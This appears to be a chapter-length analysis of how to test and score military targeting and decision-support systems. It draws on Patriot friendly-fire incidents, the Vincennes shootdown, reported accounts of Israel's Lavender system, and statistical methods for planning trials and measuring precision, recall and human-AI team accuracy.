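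According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers sort what the radar detects into types and display the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that these exchanges had worked very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them.

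The crews could check very little. According to Hawley, the crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide. Two people in a van decided whether to launch, and their links to other radars were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone", as the Defense Science Board put it. The system ran largely automatically and the Army trained its operators to trust the software, which makes sense when dozens of missiles are arriving at once.

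The board compared nine missile engagements in Iraq with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of all warnings would have concerned friendly aircraft. A classifier with an error rate that looks negligible on a test range can therefore be dangerous when most aircraft overhead are friendly, and an operator trained to trust it has no reason to suspect this.

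Some Patriot crews had reason to doubt their displays. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a battery, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw incoming missiles that did not exist, and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. But the crews had little practice identifying aircraft themselves. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had declined.

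Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying targets. The developers did not fully correct the fault in later versions, and the crews' training and procedures never covered it. Everyone assumed, without testing it, that the operators would make up for the software's errors. Evaluators had relied heavily on questionnaires and on the opinions of experienced users, who often could not judge functions they had barely used. The Army also treated soldiers' performance as a supportability issue, like maintenance, rather than as part of system performance.

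Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much. He quotes a description of Patriot's culture as emphasising "trusting the system without question", and the crews did what the Army had taught them.

The Army then prepared a new version of the software and a larger command post, and Hawley's team joined the operational test. The conditions that had led to the shootdowns in Iraq were still common during the test, and so were simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The soldiers had attended training but had not reached the required standard, and the planners rewrote some events to suit them. Hawley argues that evaluators cannot tell from a test like this whether the system is bad or the crew is badly prepared. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard was too low for the new version. This finding was useful, but they had no authority to make the training commands act on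 it.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. Hawley notes that researchers had already shown that over-reliance weakens monitoring and judgement. Even diligent operators can show this bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an operator who checks every answer will find no error 99 times, and in an air defence van may run out of time.

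The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight of major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. But the crew of the *Vincennes* had plenty of control when they shot down an airliner. Aegis did not identify aircraft types or recommend firing at this one. The crew made those judgements themselves, contrary to correct data, and might have spared the airliner if they had been more inclined to believe their consoles.

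Automation also did well at the job the Army designed it for. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A crew that stopped to confirm each missile by hand might have let some through.

Testers therefore have no general reason to prefer more human control or less. For each system and its operators, they have to measure how often people accept the machine's advice when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right. Lowering one rate can raise the other. Training that makes operators more suspicious of the machine may keep them from shooting down a friendly aircraft like the Tornado, but it may also lead them to let a missile through.

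### How to test a human and AI team

Testers need three results from the same kind of cases: people working without the AI, the AI without people, and the two together. Suppose intelligence analysts must decide whether each vehicle in 1,000 images is military or civilian. In this invented example the analysts alone get 800 right and the AI alone gets 900. When analysts see the AI's answer first, the results are:

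| | Analysts accept the AI's answer | Analysts overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 images) | 855 right decisions | 45 wrong decisions |
| AI wrong (100 images) | 70 wrong decisions | 30 right decisions |

The team gets 855 + 30, or 885, right, which is much better than the analysts do unaided but worse than the AI does alone. A test that made only one of these comparisons would miss a result the commander needs to know.

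The same sum works for any system in which a user has two options. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *f* the share of right answers that users accept, and *o* the share of wrong answers that they overrule:

team accuracy = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *o*

The team does better than the AI alone only if users catch more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − *a*) × *o* is larger than *a* × (1 − *f*). In the example, they would have to catch more than 45 of the 100 errors. If the AI improved to 980 right answers and analysts still rejected 5 per cent of those, they would spoil 49 answers and have only 20 errors left to correct, so the team would do worse than the AI alone even if they caught every error. As a model improves, users can add to its accuracy only by overruling it rarely and mostly when it is wrong.

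These sums give every mistake equal weight, which is wrong for targeting, where mistaking an ambulance for a military truck is worse than the reverse. Testers should at least count the two kinds of error separately.

A good model makes too few mistakes for a tester to learn how users handle them. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, an analyst who looks at 50 images will see about one error. The tester therefore has to plant some wrong answers. Ten in 50 would be too many, because analysts would soon learn that the machine was unreliable and check everything, which they wouldn't do in service. The tester should instead give each analyst one or two and use more analysts. Sixty analysts with two planted errors each provide 120 chances to see whether an analyst notices.

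The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. If a recogniser struggles in snow, the tester should plant errors in snowy scenes, with the high confidence scores the recogniser would actually give. Some errors should be omissions, where the AI misses a real target. The tester also needs cases where the AI is right but its answer looks odd, to measure how often operators overrule it without good reason. When a language model drafts plans, there may be no single right answer to alter, but the tester can plant a checkable flaw, such as a unit without enough fuel for its route or a summary that reverses the meaning of its source.

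People who catch a machine's errors in a quiet room may miss them when they are rushed or busy. Testers can run the same cases with ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes for each decision, and then again with a second emergency under way. On the *Vincennes*, that emergency was the gunboat battle, which had the captain's attention. Crist suggested adding measures of stress and overload to the Navy's battle simulations. Testing people near the end of a twelve-hour shift would also be worthwhile, since the habit of accepting the machine's output may take hours to form.

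**Choosing and preparing the people.** Analysts who have already judged an image will remember it, so each person should see different images with and without the AI. Half the group should start with the AI and half without it. Participants should come from ordinary units with ordinary training, and testers should measure their skill beforehand so they can tell whether a poor score comes from the software or the training. The National Academies study for the Air Force argues that designers, testers and operators of AI must work together far more closely than they do on other systems. That is good advice during development, but operators who have spent a year advising the designers are no longer typical and should not be the only ones in the final test.

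Testers of an AI system need logs of each recommendation, what the user opened before deciding, how long that took and what the user changed, because users can misremember what happened. Several members of the *Vincennes*'s crew sincerely remembered the airliner flying at about 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, it reached that height only as it fell, after the missiles had hit it. Interviews alone would have given investigators a consistent but false account. Nothing recorded what the captain and his two senior advisers did at their displays.

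The Department of Defense manual for testing AI covers much of this in general terms. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it goes outside its expected limits, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual also requires testers to measure operators' mental and physical state. But it leaves the method to the testers. They could submit a questionnaire asking analysts whether they would notice an unexpected answer, as Patriot's evaluators did with similar questionnaires, though it would provide almost no evidence of whether the analysts do notice. Testers should be required to plant errors when they test any AI that recommends targets.

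### Whether a human approver makes testing the AI unnecessary

The two air defence cases provide evidence on most of the premises of an argument against testing AI decision-support systems separately. Supporters of these systems often stress that a person approves every strike. One could go further and argue that the software is just another adviser, whose mistakes the approver will catch, and that testing it separately adds delay and little safety because armed forces already train and certify the officers who approve strikes.

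With Maven, a person approves a strike before the order goes out but reviews only what reaches the screen, so approval does not protect against what the software leaves out. If the software ranks 500 possible targets and the staff has time for 30, the ranking in effect eliminates the other 470 before anyone reviews them. The software may also have missed a school next to one of the 30.

A second approval is a weak check if the approver has no independent information. The captain of the *Vincennes* told the regional commander that an Iranian F-14 was closing and that he intended to engage it. The commander agreed and told him to warn the aircraft first. The Department of Defense investigation found that the commander had no usable live data to check the report against, so his approval added authority but no information. An officer who approves an AI-nominated target from the same satellite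 picture the AI used, with the AI's box already drawn around the vehicle, is in a similar position. The approval would be a much better check if the officer also had data from a second sensor or the judgment of an analyst who had not seen the AI's answer.

Operators may not have time to judge what the machine recommends. The Patriot crew had under ten seconds, and officers reportedly approved some targets nominated by Israeli systems almost as quickly. Some headquarters work allows hours. The same officer using the same software may have enough time for a planned strike on a bridge but not for a strike on a moving launcher.

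The Patriot programme relied on the untested assumption that the person approving an engagement could recognise a mistake and would act on it. Operators need to know how the system tends to fail, and the people who could have explained this to the Patriot crews did not. Operators also need to feel free to overrule the system. An officer whose commander praises the targeting cell's speed may hesitate to delay a strike over a doubt.

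Suppose approvers caught 80 per cent of the AI's mistakes. In every 1,000 recommendations, 2 bad ones would get through if the AI were wrong about 1 target in 100, and 40 would if it were wrong about 1 in 5. Nobody could tell these cases apart without measuring the AI's own error rate. In the second case, the approvers would also have 200 mistakes to find instead of 10, which would take more time and would probably lower the share they caught.

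A commander cannot predict how the headquarters will perform from a score for the AI alone. A moderately accurate model whose weaknesses the staff know could do less harm than a better one they never question. Human review may be enough for some uses, such as drafting a routine supply request that a clerk will check line by line. For targeting, the approver's ability to catch errors needs its own test, like any other claim about performance. Separate tests of the AI also show approvers where it tends to be wrong, which they can't work out from the screen.

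## How to score a system that recommends targets

A crew listening nearby can usually tell whether a torpedo exploded when it hit a hull. A recommendation to strike a building is harder to score, because someone has to establish what the building was, often from the same pictures the software used. Even physical events can be hard to score. Television crews filmed Patriot missiles flying toward Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, but eight years later physicists and engineers were still arguing about how many Scuds the Patriots had destroyed.

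### How many Scuds Patriot destroyed

Patriot batteries fired at least one missile at each of about 44 Scuds. During the war officials claimed a 100 per cent success rate, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, who served on an American Physical Society panel set up to examine the dispute, gives the Army's official rate as 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992. By then the Army had high confidence in the destruction of only 25 per cent of the warheads.

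Patriots were built to explode near a Scud and spray it with metal pellets, which were likely to destroy the warhead only within about 5 to 10 metres. A Patriot that never found its target blew itself up, which could look like an interception from the ground. The crew's console was not much more reliable. It showed a probable kill when the missile exploded at about the expected moment, but the Patriot office's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance. The Scuds also tended to break up on the way down, so crews fired at least 45 per cent of their 158 missiles at debris or false targets.

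Patriot batteries had almost no data recorders, so the Army relied on telephone reports from units and on searches for damage. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to Congress, described problems with both sources. In several instances, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The damage report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. One engineer produced it after 24 days in the country, reaching each site days or weeks late, when many of the craters had already been filled. He assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless he found damage from it, although some units had never looked for damage.

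The House committee also noticed that some Scuds broke up and landed as duds even though no Patriot had engaged them. When a Patriot had been fired at a Scud, the Army treated the same signs as evidence of success. The Army needed to compare the two groups before crediting the Patriot with any of the duds.

The Army's definitions also allowed generous scoring. According to Hildreth's 1992 study for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a "warhead kill" meant that Patriot had destroyed the warhead or turned it into a dud, and a "mission kill" meant that it had diverted the Scud without significant damage in the defended area. A "no kill" required a large explosion on the ground that caused significant damage, whereas Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. The Army claimed success against 40 per cent of the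 Scuds it engaged over Israel, or about six. The Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with one warhead and perhaps partial damage to two others.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of Patriot engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. It found weaker evidence in another 16 per cent, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. These figures count only engagements with evidence of success, so Patriot's true success rate could have been higher or lower.

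### The argument over the television pictures

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to use news footage to judge attempts to intercept Scuds. A television camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud at two kilometres a second travels about 67 metres between frames. The footage therefore can't confirm a hit, which depends on a few metres, but it can reveal a large miss. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap between the Scud and the explosion was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames, or about 200 metres at that speed. They counted 24 clear misses in 32 attempts. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked at what came out of the fireball and whether a flash followed on the ground.

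*Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) reported many misses and a few hits that left the warhead intact. Using later footage, Lewis and Postol scored 29 engagements and found 28 failures, one doubtful case and no destroyed warheads.

The Army and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, replied that nobody could judge an engagement from such footage. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) sided with them, citing experts who said that 30 frames a second was too slow because cameras at missile tests record 120 to 250. But GAO looked at selected videos without doing a technical review of them, and Sullivan and colleagues thought the objection irrelevant to misses of hundreds of metres. They also found that the two sets of scores could not both be right, because the critics counted 26 failures among the engagements on film, even after leaving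 out the doubtful case and two possible duplicates, while the Army admitted only 18 in the whole war.

In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), the Raytheon engineers Stein and Kantelis and the physicist Peter Zimmerman argued that under the critics' rules Patriot could hardly ever have scored a success. Only 8 of the 29 failures the critics counted involved extensive damage on the ground, and 4 more rested on clear misses. Most of the others depended on a flash at impact, which the three said a disabled Scud could also produce, because an intact one hits the ground with more energy than its explosive contains. Accepting only the first 12 failures removes the contradiction with the Army's count of 18 successes.

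The argument about flashes holds for a Scud that lands whole, but these Scuds usually broke up. By the panel's figures, a warhead falling alone would hit the ground with kinetic energy equal to only about 7 per cent of the energy in its explosive. The sides also disagreed over what counted as a dud. The Army had listed four Scuds as duds because enough of each survived to confirm that it had not exploded. The panel concluded that all the other warheads that reached the ground had exploded, but Stein and colleagues said some had not.

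The critics were probably closer to the truth, especially since Israel searched its impact sites quickly and systematically and also found very few successes. But nobody can recover the real number. Recorders on the radars and fast cameras near the batteries would have settled most of the argument if both sides had agreed beforehand on what counted as a success.

### Precision and recall

When software recommends targets, testers need at least two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are military, and recall is the share of military objects that the software flags. Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. With a recall of 90 per cent, it flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 civilian objects, which is 99. Of the 189 objects it flags, 90 are military, so its precision is about 48 per cent, and an officer who struck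 everything on the list would hit more civilian objects than military ones.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless when real targets are rare. The same software classifies 98.9 per cent of all the objects correctly, mostly because it ignores 9,801 civilian ones, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent.

Precision depends heavily on how rare they are. If *s* is the share of objects that are military, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

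precision = (*r* × *s*) ÷ (*r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*))

With the same recall of 90 per cent and false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the results are:

| Military objects among 10,000 | Military objects flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

A contractor who tests software on a set of pictures that is half tanks can truthfully report 99 per cent precision, even though most of the targets the software recommended over a city would be wrong. Precision can also fall during a campaign without the software changing, because the army destroys the real targets and the civilian objects remain. If only 50 of the original 100 military objects are left, precision drops from 48 to 31 per cent.

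Users can trade precision for recall by lowering the threshold at which the software flags an object. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 98 per cent and the false alarm rate to 5 per cent. The software now finds 98 of the 100 military objects but also flags 495 civilian ones, so precision falls to about 17 per cent. A navy searching for a submarine might accept that, because a false alarm wastes a flight. It would be indefensible for a list of buildings to bomb unless someone checked each one properly.

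### Lavender and its sample check

The best-known public figure for the accuracy of a targeting system comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation of the Israeli army's campaign in Gaza written with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program called Lavender that learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their communication patterns. The program then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, the officers said, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

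According to this account, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its general use. One officer said that from then on he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

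If the sample was random, several hundred cases were probably enough to put the 90 per cent figure within a few points of the true value. But the staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the figure measures precision, not recall, and applies only to the threshold in use that day. The officers said that the threshold changed, and that the army attacked at a lower one when targets ran short.

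A small rise in the share of non-militants wrongly listed could have substantially lowered precision, the share of listed people who were militants. Suppose precision was 90 per cent on a list of 37,000 people, drawn from some 2.3 million residents. The 3,700 people wrongly listed would be only about 1 in 600 of the non-militants. If a lower threshold doubled that error rate without finding many more militants, precision would fall to little more than 80 per cent.

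The meaning of "affiliation" matters even more. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose meaning, they would have scored a civil defence worker as a correct answer. The check also concerned only who a person was, so it could not show whether that person still had the phone that the army later followed to a house. The sources described people in Gaza changing phones constantly and passing them to relatives.

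One of the officers defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since angry and exhausted people also make bad judgements, but the sample check did not test it. A test would have given the same cases to analysts working without Lavender and scored their judgements and Lavender's against better evidence. The officers also said the system's errors fell on particular groups, including police, militants' relatives and people who shared a name with an operative, a pattern that an average accuracy of 90 per cent does not show.

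The Israeli military rejects the account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify every target. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended Lavender a few days after the story appeared (UPI, 2024).

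The denial is hard to reconcile with a recording of a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained. An Israeli officer described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with staff setting the threshold, but he stressed that people made the final decision. However, the sources are anonymous, and the Guardian's story does not independently confirm their accounts, because +972 shared them with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

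The military could answer much of the criticism with one figure from its own records, the share of nominations that analysts rejected. If analysts examined every nomination independently, they must have rejected some, and that share would show how much difference their examination made. A rate near zero would mean either that the software was almost perfect or that the analysts were not really checking.

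### Who decides the right answer

Testers score a system against a set of correct answers, which they call the ground truth. For a picture of a tank, the ground truth is fairly easy to establish, at least if someone can inspect the tank in person. When the question is whether a man belongs to an armed group, the ground truth is usually another analyst's opinion.

Scoring a system against analysts' labels becomes circular when the analysts who label the test data also labelled the training data, or trained in the same unit as those who did. If they habitually mark any pickup truck parked near a known militant's house as military, the model learns the habit, the test labels contain it too, and the software scores well by repeating their mistake. Newport's depth recorder agreed with the Mark 14 torpedo's depth control for much the same reason. Such a test can still show that the software does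 the analysts' work faster, which may be useful, but not that the software or the analysts are right.

A system that recommends targets is harder to score than a tank recogniser because the legal status of a person or building can change. The Israeli statement gives the usual rule that members of an organised armed group and people who directly participate in hostilities are lawful targets. A civilian who joins the fighting generally loses protection only while doing so, and a school that becomes an ammunition store may later become a school again. A "military" label therefore needs a date and a reason, and one that was right when an analyst wrote it can be wrong by the time the software is tested.

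Striking a correctly identified target may still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders judge this from what they know beforehand, as the Israeli statement stresses, so testers can't score a recommendation by its result alone. A reckless strike may kill no civilians because the family next door happened to be away, and a careful one may kill someone nobody could have known was there. Testers should record both the result and the quality of the decision, and should not let either one excuse the other.

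A ranked list can also be in the wrong order, even if every target on it is lawful. If the software puts an empty depot above a launcher that is about to fire, precision stays at 100 per cent. To check the ranking, testers can ask experienced officers to choose a top 30 from the same material and count how many of those targets appear in the software's top 30. An officer's priorities depend on the commander's plan, so testers have to give the officers and the software the same plan.

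Targets that the software never flagged are the easiest to forget, because analysts examine the list, aircraft strike from it, and any later investigation starts with the places that were struck. In the example with 10,000 objects, the software leaves 9,811 unflagged, of which 10 are military. Analysts who checked 500 of the unflagged objects at random would probably find one military target or none. If an army retrains the model on its own confirmed strikes, the new training data will also lack the kinds of target the model misses.

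### Substitutes for a known answer

The best substitute for scoring the system in combat is an exercise in which the testers know what every object is and where it is at every moment. They put military vehicles, decoys and ordinary traffic in an area and fit each one with a satellite tracker. They can then count the targets the software missed as well as its false alarms. Patriot's testers could also check its results, because several high-speed cameras recorded each interception, but those cameras weren't there in combat.

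Exercises usually contain too high a proportion of real targets. If 200 of 2,000 vehicles are military, software with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will have a precision of 91 per cent. If one vehicle in a hundred is military, the same software's precision will be 48 per cent. Testers should report recall and false alarms separately, then calculate precision for the share of targets they expect in the place of use. They also need to include civilian objects that are easily mistaken for targets, such as farm machinery and ambulances, because a false-alarm rate measured on family cars would be too low.

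Exercises work less well for systems that judge people. Testers could give volunteers phones and scripts, casting some as militants and others as the militants' cousins, neighbours and doctors, but the scripts would reflect the testers' own beliefs about how militants behave.

When the right answer for a real case is uncertain, several analysts can review it without seeing the software's answer or one another's. They should not be the people who labelled the training data, and they should have sources that the software lacked, such as a second sensor or an informant's report. The test set should mix flagged and unflagged cases so that the analysts can't guess which is which. To find missed targets with less work, testers can include extra cases that scored just below the threshold and give them less weight in the final figure. Testers still need some cases with much lower scores, because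 the software may have given a real target a very low score.

The reviewers will disagree, and the testers should report how often. In a hypothetical test, three analysts review 300 cases and agree unanimously on 240. The software matches them on 228 of those, or 95 per cent, and matches the majority on 30 of the other 60, so its overall score is 86 per cent. A report that dropped the disputed cases without saying so would have claimed 95. If the three analysts can't agree on a fifth of the cases, the question itself may be too vague to hand to software, as one of +972's sources thought about the boundary of membership in Hamas.

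Testers can also replay past operations. They feed the software the recorded data in the order it arrived, without anything the staff learned later, and compare its recommendations with what investigators established from captured documents or site visits. This tests the software on real enemies, real civilians and a realistic share of targets. However, the answers exist only where somebody investigated, so they omit whatever the original staff overlooked. A language model may also have learned the outcome from later news reports in its training data. Testers can use recent operations that the press never covered, or change the names and places, though a model may still identify a famous battle.

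## How many trials are enough

Once testers can score a trial, they have to decide how many to run. A bad weapon can pass by luck if they run too few, but running too many wastes money and keeps a good weapon from the troops.

### What an unbroken run of successes proves

Suppose an army wants a missile that works at least 90 per cent of the time. If the true rate is exactly 90 per cent, the chance that 16 shots all work is 0.9^16, or about 18.5 per cent. A less reliable missile would have an even smaller chance. So if testers fire 16 missiles and all of them work, statisticians say they have 80 per cent confidence that the missile meets the requirement. This does not mean that there is an 80 per cent chance the missile is good enough, which would also depend on what people knew before the test.

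For any requirement, the number of trials without a failure is

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

rounded up, where R is the required reliability, C is the confidence and ln is the natural logarithm, a function on any scientific calculator. Jose (2023), writing in Quality Digest, calls this the success run theorem.

| Required reliability | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 16 |
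| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the army will tolerate, so cutting that rate to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. The documentation for the Python package `reliability` works through the last case in the table and warns that a single failure defeats the claim that the system meets the required rate.

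That rule often rejects good weapons. A missile that works 95 per cent of the time, well above the requirement, has only a 44 per cent chance of getting through 16 shots without a failure. Buyers can avoid this by running more trials and allowing a few failures. *Test and Evaluation*, a collection of case studies from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that supports the Director, describes how the Pentagon does this when testing new combat helmet designs. Testers fire 240 pistol rounds and allow no more than three to penetrate. By similar arithmetic, a design that lets through 0.5 per cent of rounds meets this limit about 97 per cent of the time, and one that lets through 3 per cent meets it about 7 per cent of the time.

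### What two shots prove

The exploder that the Navy later fitted to the Mark 14 torpedo worked once in two live shots in 1926. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with any true success rate from about 1 to 99 per cent. An exploder with a success rate of 1.3 per cent would still work at least once in two shots 2.5 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 98.7 per cent would fail at least once equally often.

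A short test is much better at showing that a weapon is unreliable than that it is reliable. If half of all torpedoes fail, five shots have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one failure. A navy that can't fire the 59 or 299 shots needed to show that a torpedo is reliable can still fire enough to find out that it is very unreliable.

Distinguishing an adequate weapon from a slightly worse one takes more shots. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), a set of training materials, gives the example of a missile that must hit 80 per cent of the time. If it hits only 70 per cent of the time, testers need 55 shots to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing, while keeping the risk of failing a good missile to about 20 per cent. The chance of noticing a real difference is called the test's power.

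Testers can often get the same statistical power from fewer trials by measuring a quantity instead of recording only success or failure. A missile that lands two metres outside the limit and one that lands two hundred metres away both count as misses, but testers learn far more about the weapon from the distances. For a chemical detector, the training materials suggest recording how long it takes to detect the agent, instead of whether it did so within a minute.

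### Varying several conditions at once

An older way to plan a test was to change one condition at a time or repeat the single condition named in the requirement. Design of experiments is a set of statistical methods for varying several conditions together, so that each trial helps answer several questions.

The training materials include a small example. Testers measure how far away a system detects a target, in 12 runs. Half the targets are slow and half are fast, and half of each group use countermeasures, such as decoys or jamming. The average detection ranges, in unstated units, are:

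| | Slow target | Fast target |
|---|---|---|
| With countermeasures (3 runs each) | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Without countermeasures (3 runs each) | 6.3 | 4.0 |

To find the effect of countermeasures, testers compare the top six runs (an average of 2.3) with the bottom six (5.1). To find the effect of speed, they compare the left six with the right six (3.8 and 3.6). Every run counts in both comparisons. The table also shows an interaction, in which the effect of one condition depends on another. Speed hardly matters on average, but fast targets are easier to detect than slow ones when they use countermeasures and harder when they don't. Testers who varied only speed, and never used countermeasures, would have wrongly concluded that fast targets are always harder to detect.

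Analysing all 12 runs together gave testers margins of error 25 to 50 per cent narrower than analysing each group of three separately. This works only if the results scatter about equally in every group and the testers run the trials in random order. If they do all the short-range shots first, the crew's practice makes the long-range results look better than they should.

In DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010), Michael Gilmore, then the office's director, told the armed services to adopt these methods. He wanted every test plan to state its statistical power and confidence, so that officials could weigh the cost of more testing against what they would learn. According to *Informing the Warfighter*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, the National Research Council had already urged the Pentagon in 1998 to use such methods routinely.

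The Navy's test command was slow to follow. It warned in its manual that extra conditions could "exponentially grow the size of the test". Gilmore replied in DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) that well-chosen designs avoid this. He also objected that the command usually planned tests around one average for all conditions. A system that always works in one setting and never in another averages 50 per cent, which describes neither setting. In tests of a guided rocket, crews flew all the low runs at short range and all the high runs at long range, so nobody could tell whether height or distance had changed the results.

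The new methods did find weaknesses. For a targeting system on Navy helicopters, testers chose seven conditions with two settings each, giving 128 combinations, and ran 128 trials. IDA reports that performance was consistent except in one combination, where it was much worse, and that simple averages had hidden this. Chance describes a system for tracking moving targets that had a similar weakness against large, fast targets at night.

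A submarine sonar test is the closest precedent for testing AI. For a decade, trials at sea had shown no statistically significant improvement from the Navy's regular software updates, because the sea and the target changed each time. Testers then replayed recordings of real encounters in a laboratory to sonar operators, who used either the old software or the new. Over 120 runs, the new version cut the typical detection time by 46 per cent. The laboratory could process only one of the submarine's sonar arrays at a time, so the analysts proposed laboratory testing as a supplement to trials at sea.

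The evidence for savings is thinner. Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019), in *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later*, report that a contractor's chief engineer estimated savings of $15 million on vibration tests for the F-35 fighter and its air-to-air missile. They also found that the Pentagon has no standard way to account for test costs, which makes such estimates hard to check.

### Why 3,000 pictures may count as 144

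Testers can easily run 2,995 trials of an image recogniser because they can reuse stored pictures. But the zero-failure formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another, and trials on stored pictures often don't meet that assumption.

The Q-53 radar spots incoming shells and works out where they came from. Its testers fired 2,873 projectiles, which gave them 323 usable fire missions. To measure how accurately the radar located the gun, IDA counted each mission as one trial, because all its shells came from the same place.

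Video frames from one drone flight are alike in the same way. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a grouped sample is worth with

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how far cases in a group succeed or fail together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. Suppose a test set has 3,000 frames, 100 from each of 30 flights, and ρ is 0.2. The effective number is 3,000 ÷ 20.8, or about 144. If the software gets every frame right, the contractor may think the test has shown 99.9 per cent reliability, but 144 trials support only about 98 per cent. If ρ is 1, the set is worth 30 trials and supports about 90 per cent. Testers can't measure ρ when there are no failures to compare, so after a perfect score the cautious course is to count flights.

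The zero-failure formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, so it doesn't apply if the system is tested on summer data and then used in a winter campaign. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes modelling how often each condition occurs in the place of use, then drawing test cases in those proportions or reweighting the results to match.

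Gilmore's advice to spread trials across all the conditions, however rare, has a different aim. Even coverage is better for finding weaknesses, while testing conditions in the proportions expected in use is better for predicting the overall success rate. Testers can do both by covering conditions evenly and then weighting the results by those proportions, if they know them. For Wiesbrock's main example, a train that has to spot obstacles on its track, past records will give a good idea of the proportions. In war the enemy helps to decide them, and can make a rare condition common by fighting in it.

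Neither approach helps with a condition that nobody listed, however many trials the testers run.

### 24,219 trials for each version

Suppose testers want to check a tank recogniser over desert, forest and snow, by day, at dusk and at night, from a drone flying low, at middle height and high, and with the tank moving, parked and under a net. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 combinations. To show 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence in each combination, the testers need 299 independent trials of it without a failure, or 24,219 trials in total. If the model is retrained, they have to start the count again.

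Testing the recogniser alone requires 24,219 independent pictures, which are hard to find. Testing it with analysts is harder because of the time they need. If an analyst takes five minutes to review each recommendation, testing one version takes about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person.

Nearly every system would also fail a test that allowed no mistakes. A recogniser that was right 99.9 per cent of the time in every combination, with a tenth of the permitted error rate, would make about 24 mistakes in 24,219 trials. A workable test has to allow some failures, and the helmet test shows how to set the limits. It allows at most three penetrations overall and at most two in any one helmet size, so that good results in several sizes can't make up for a bad result in another.

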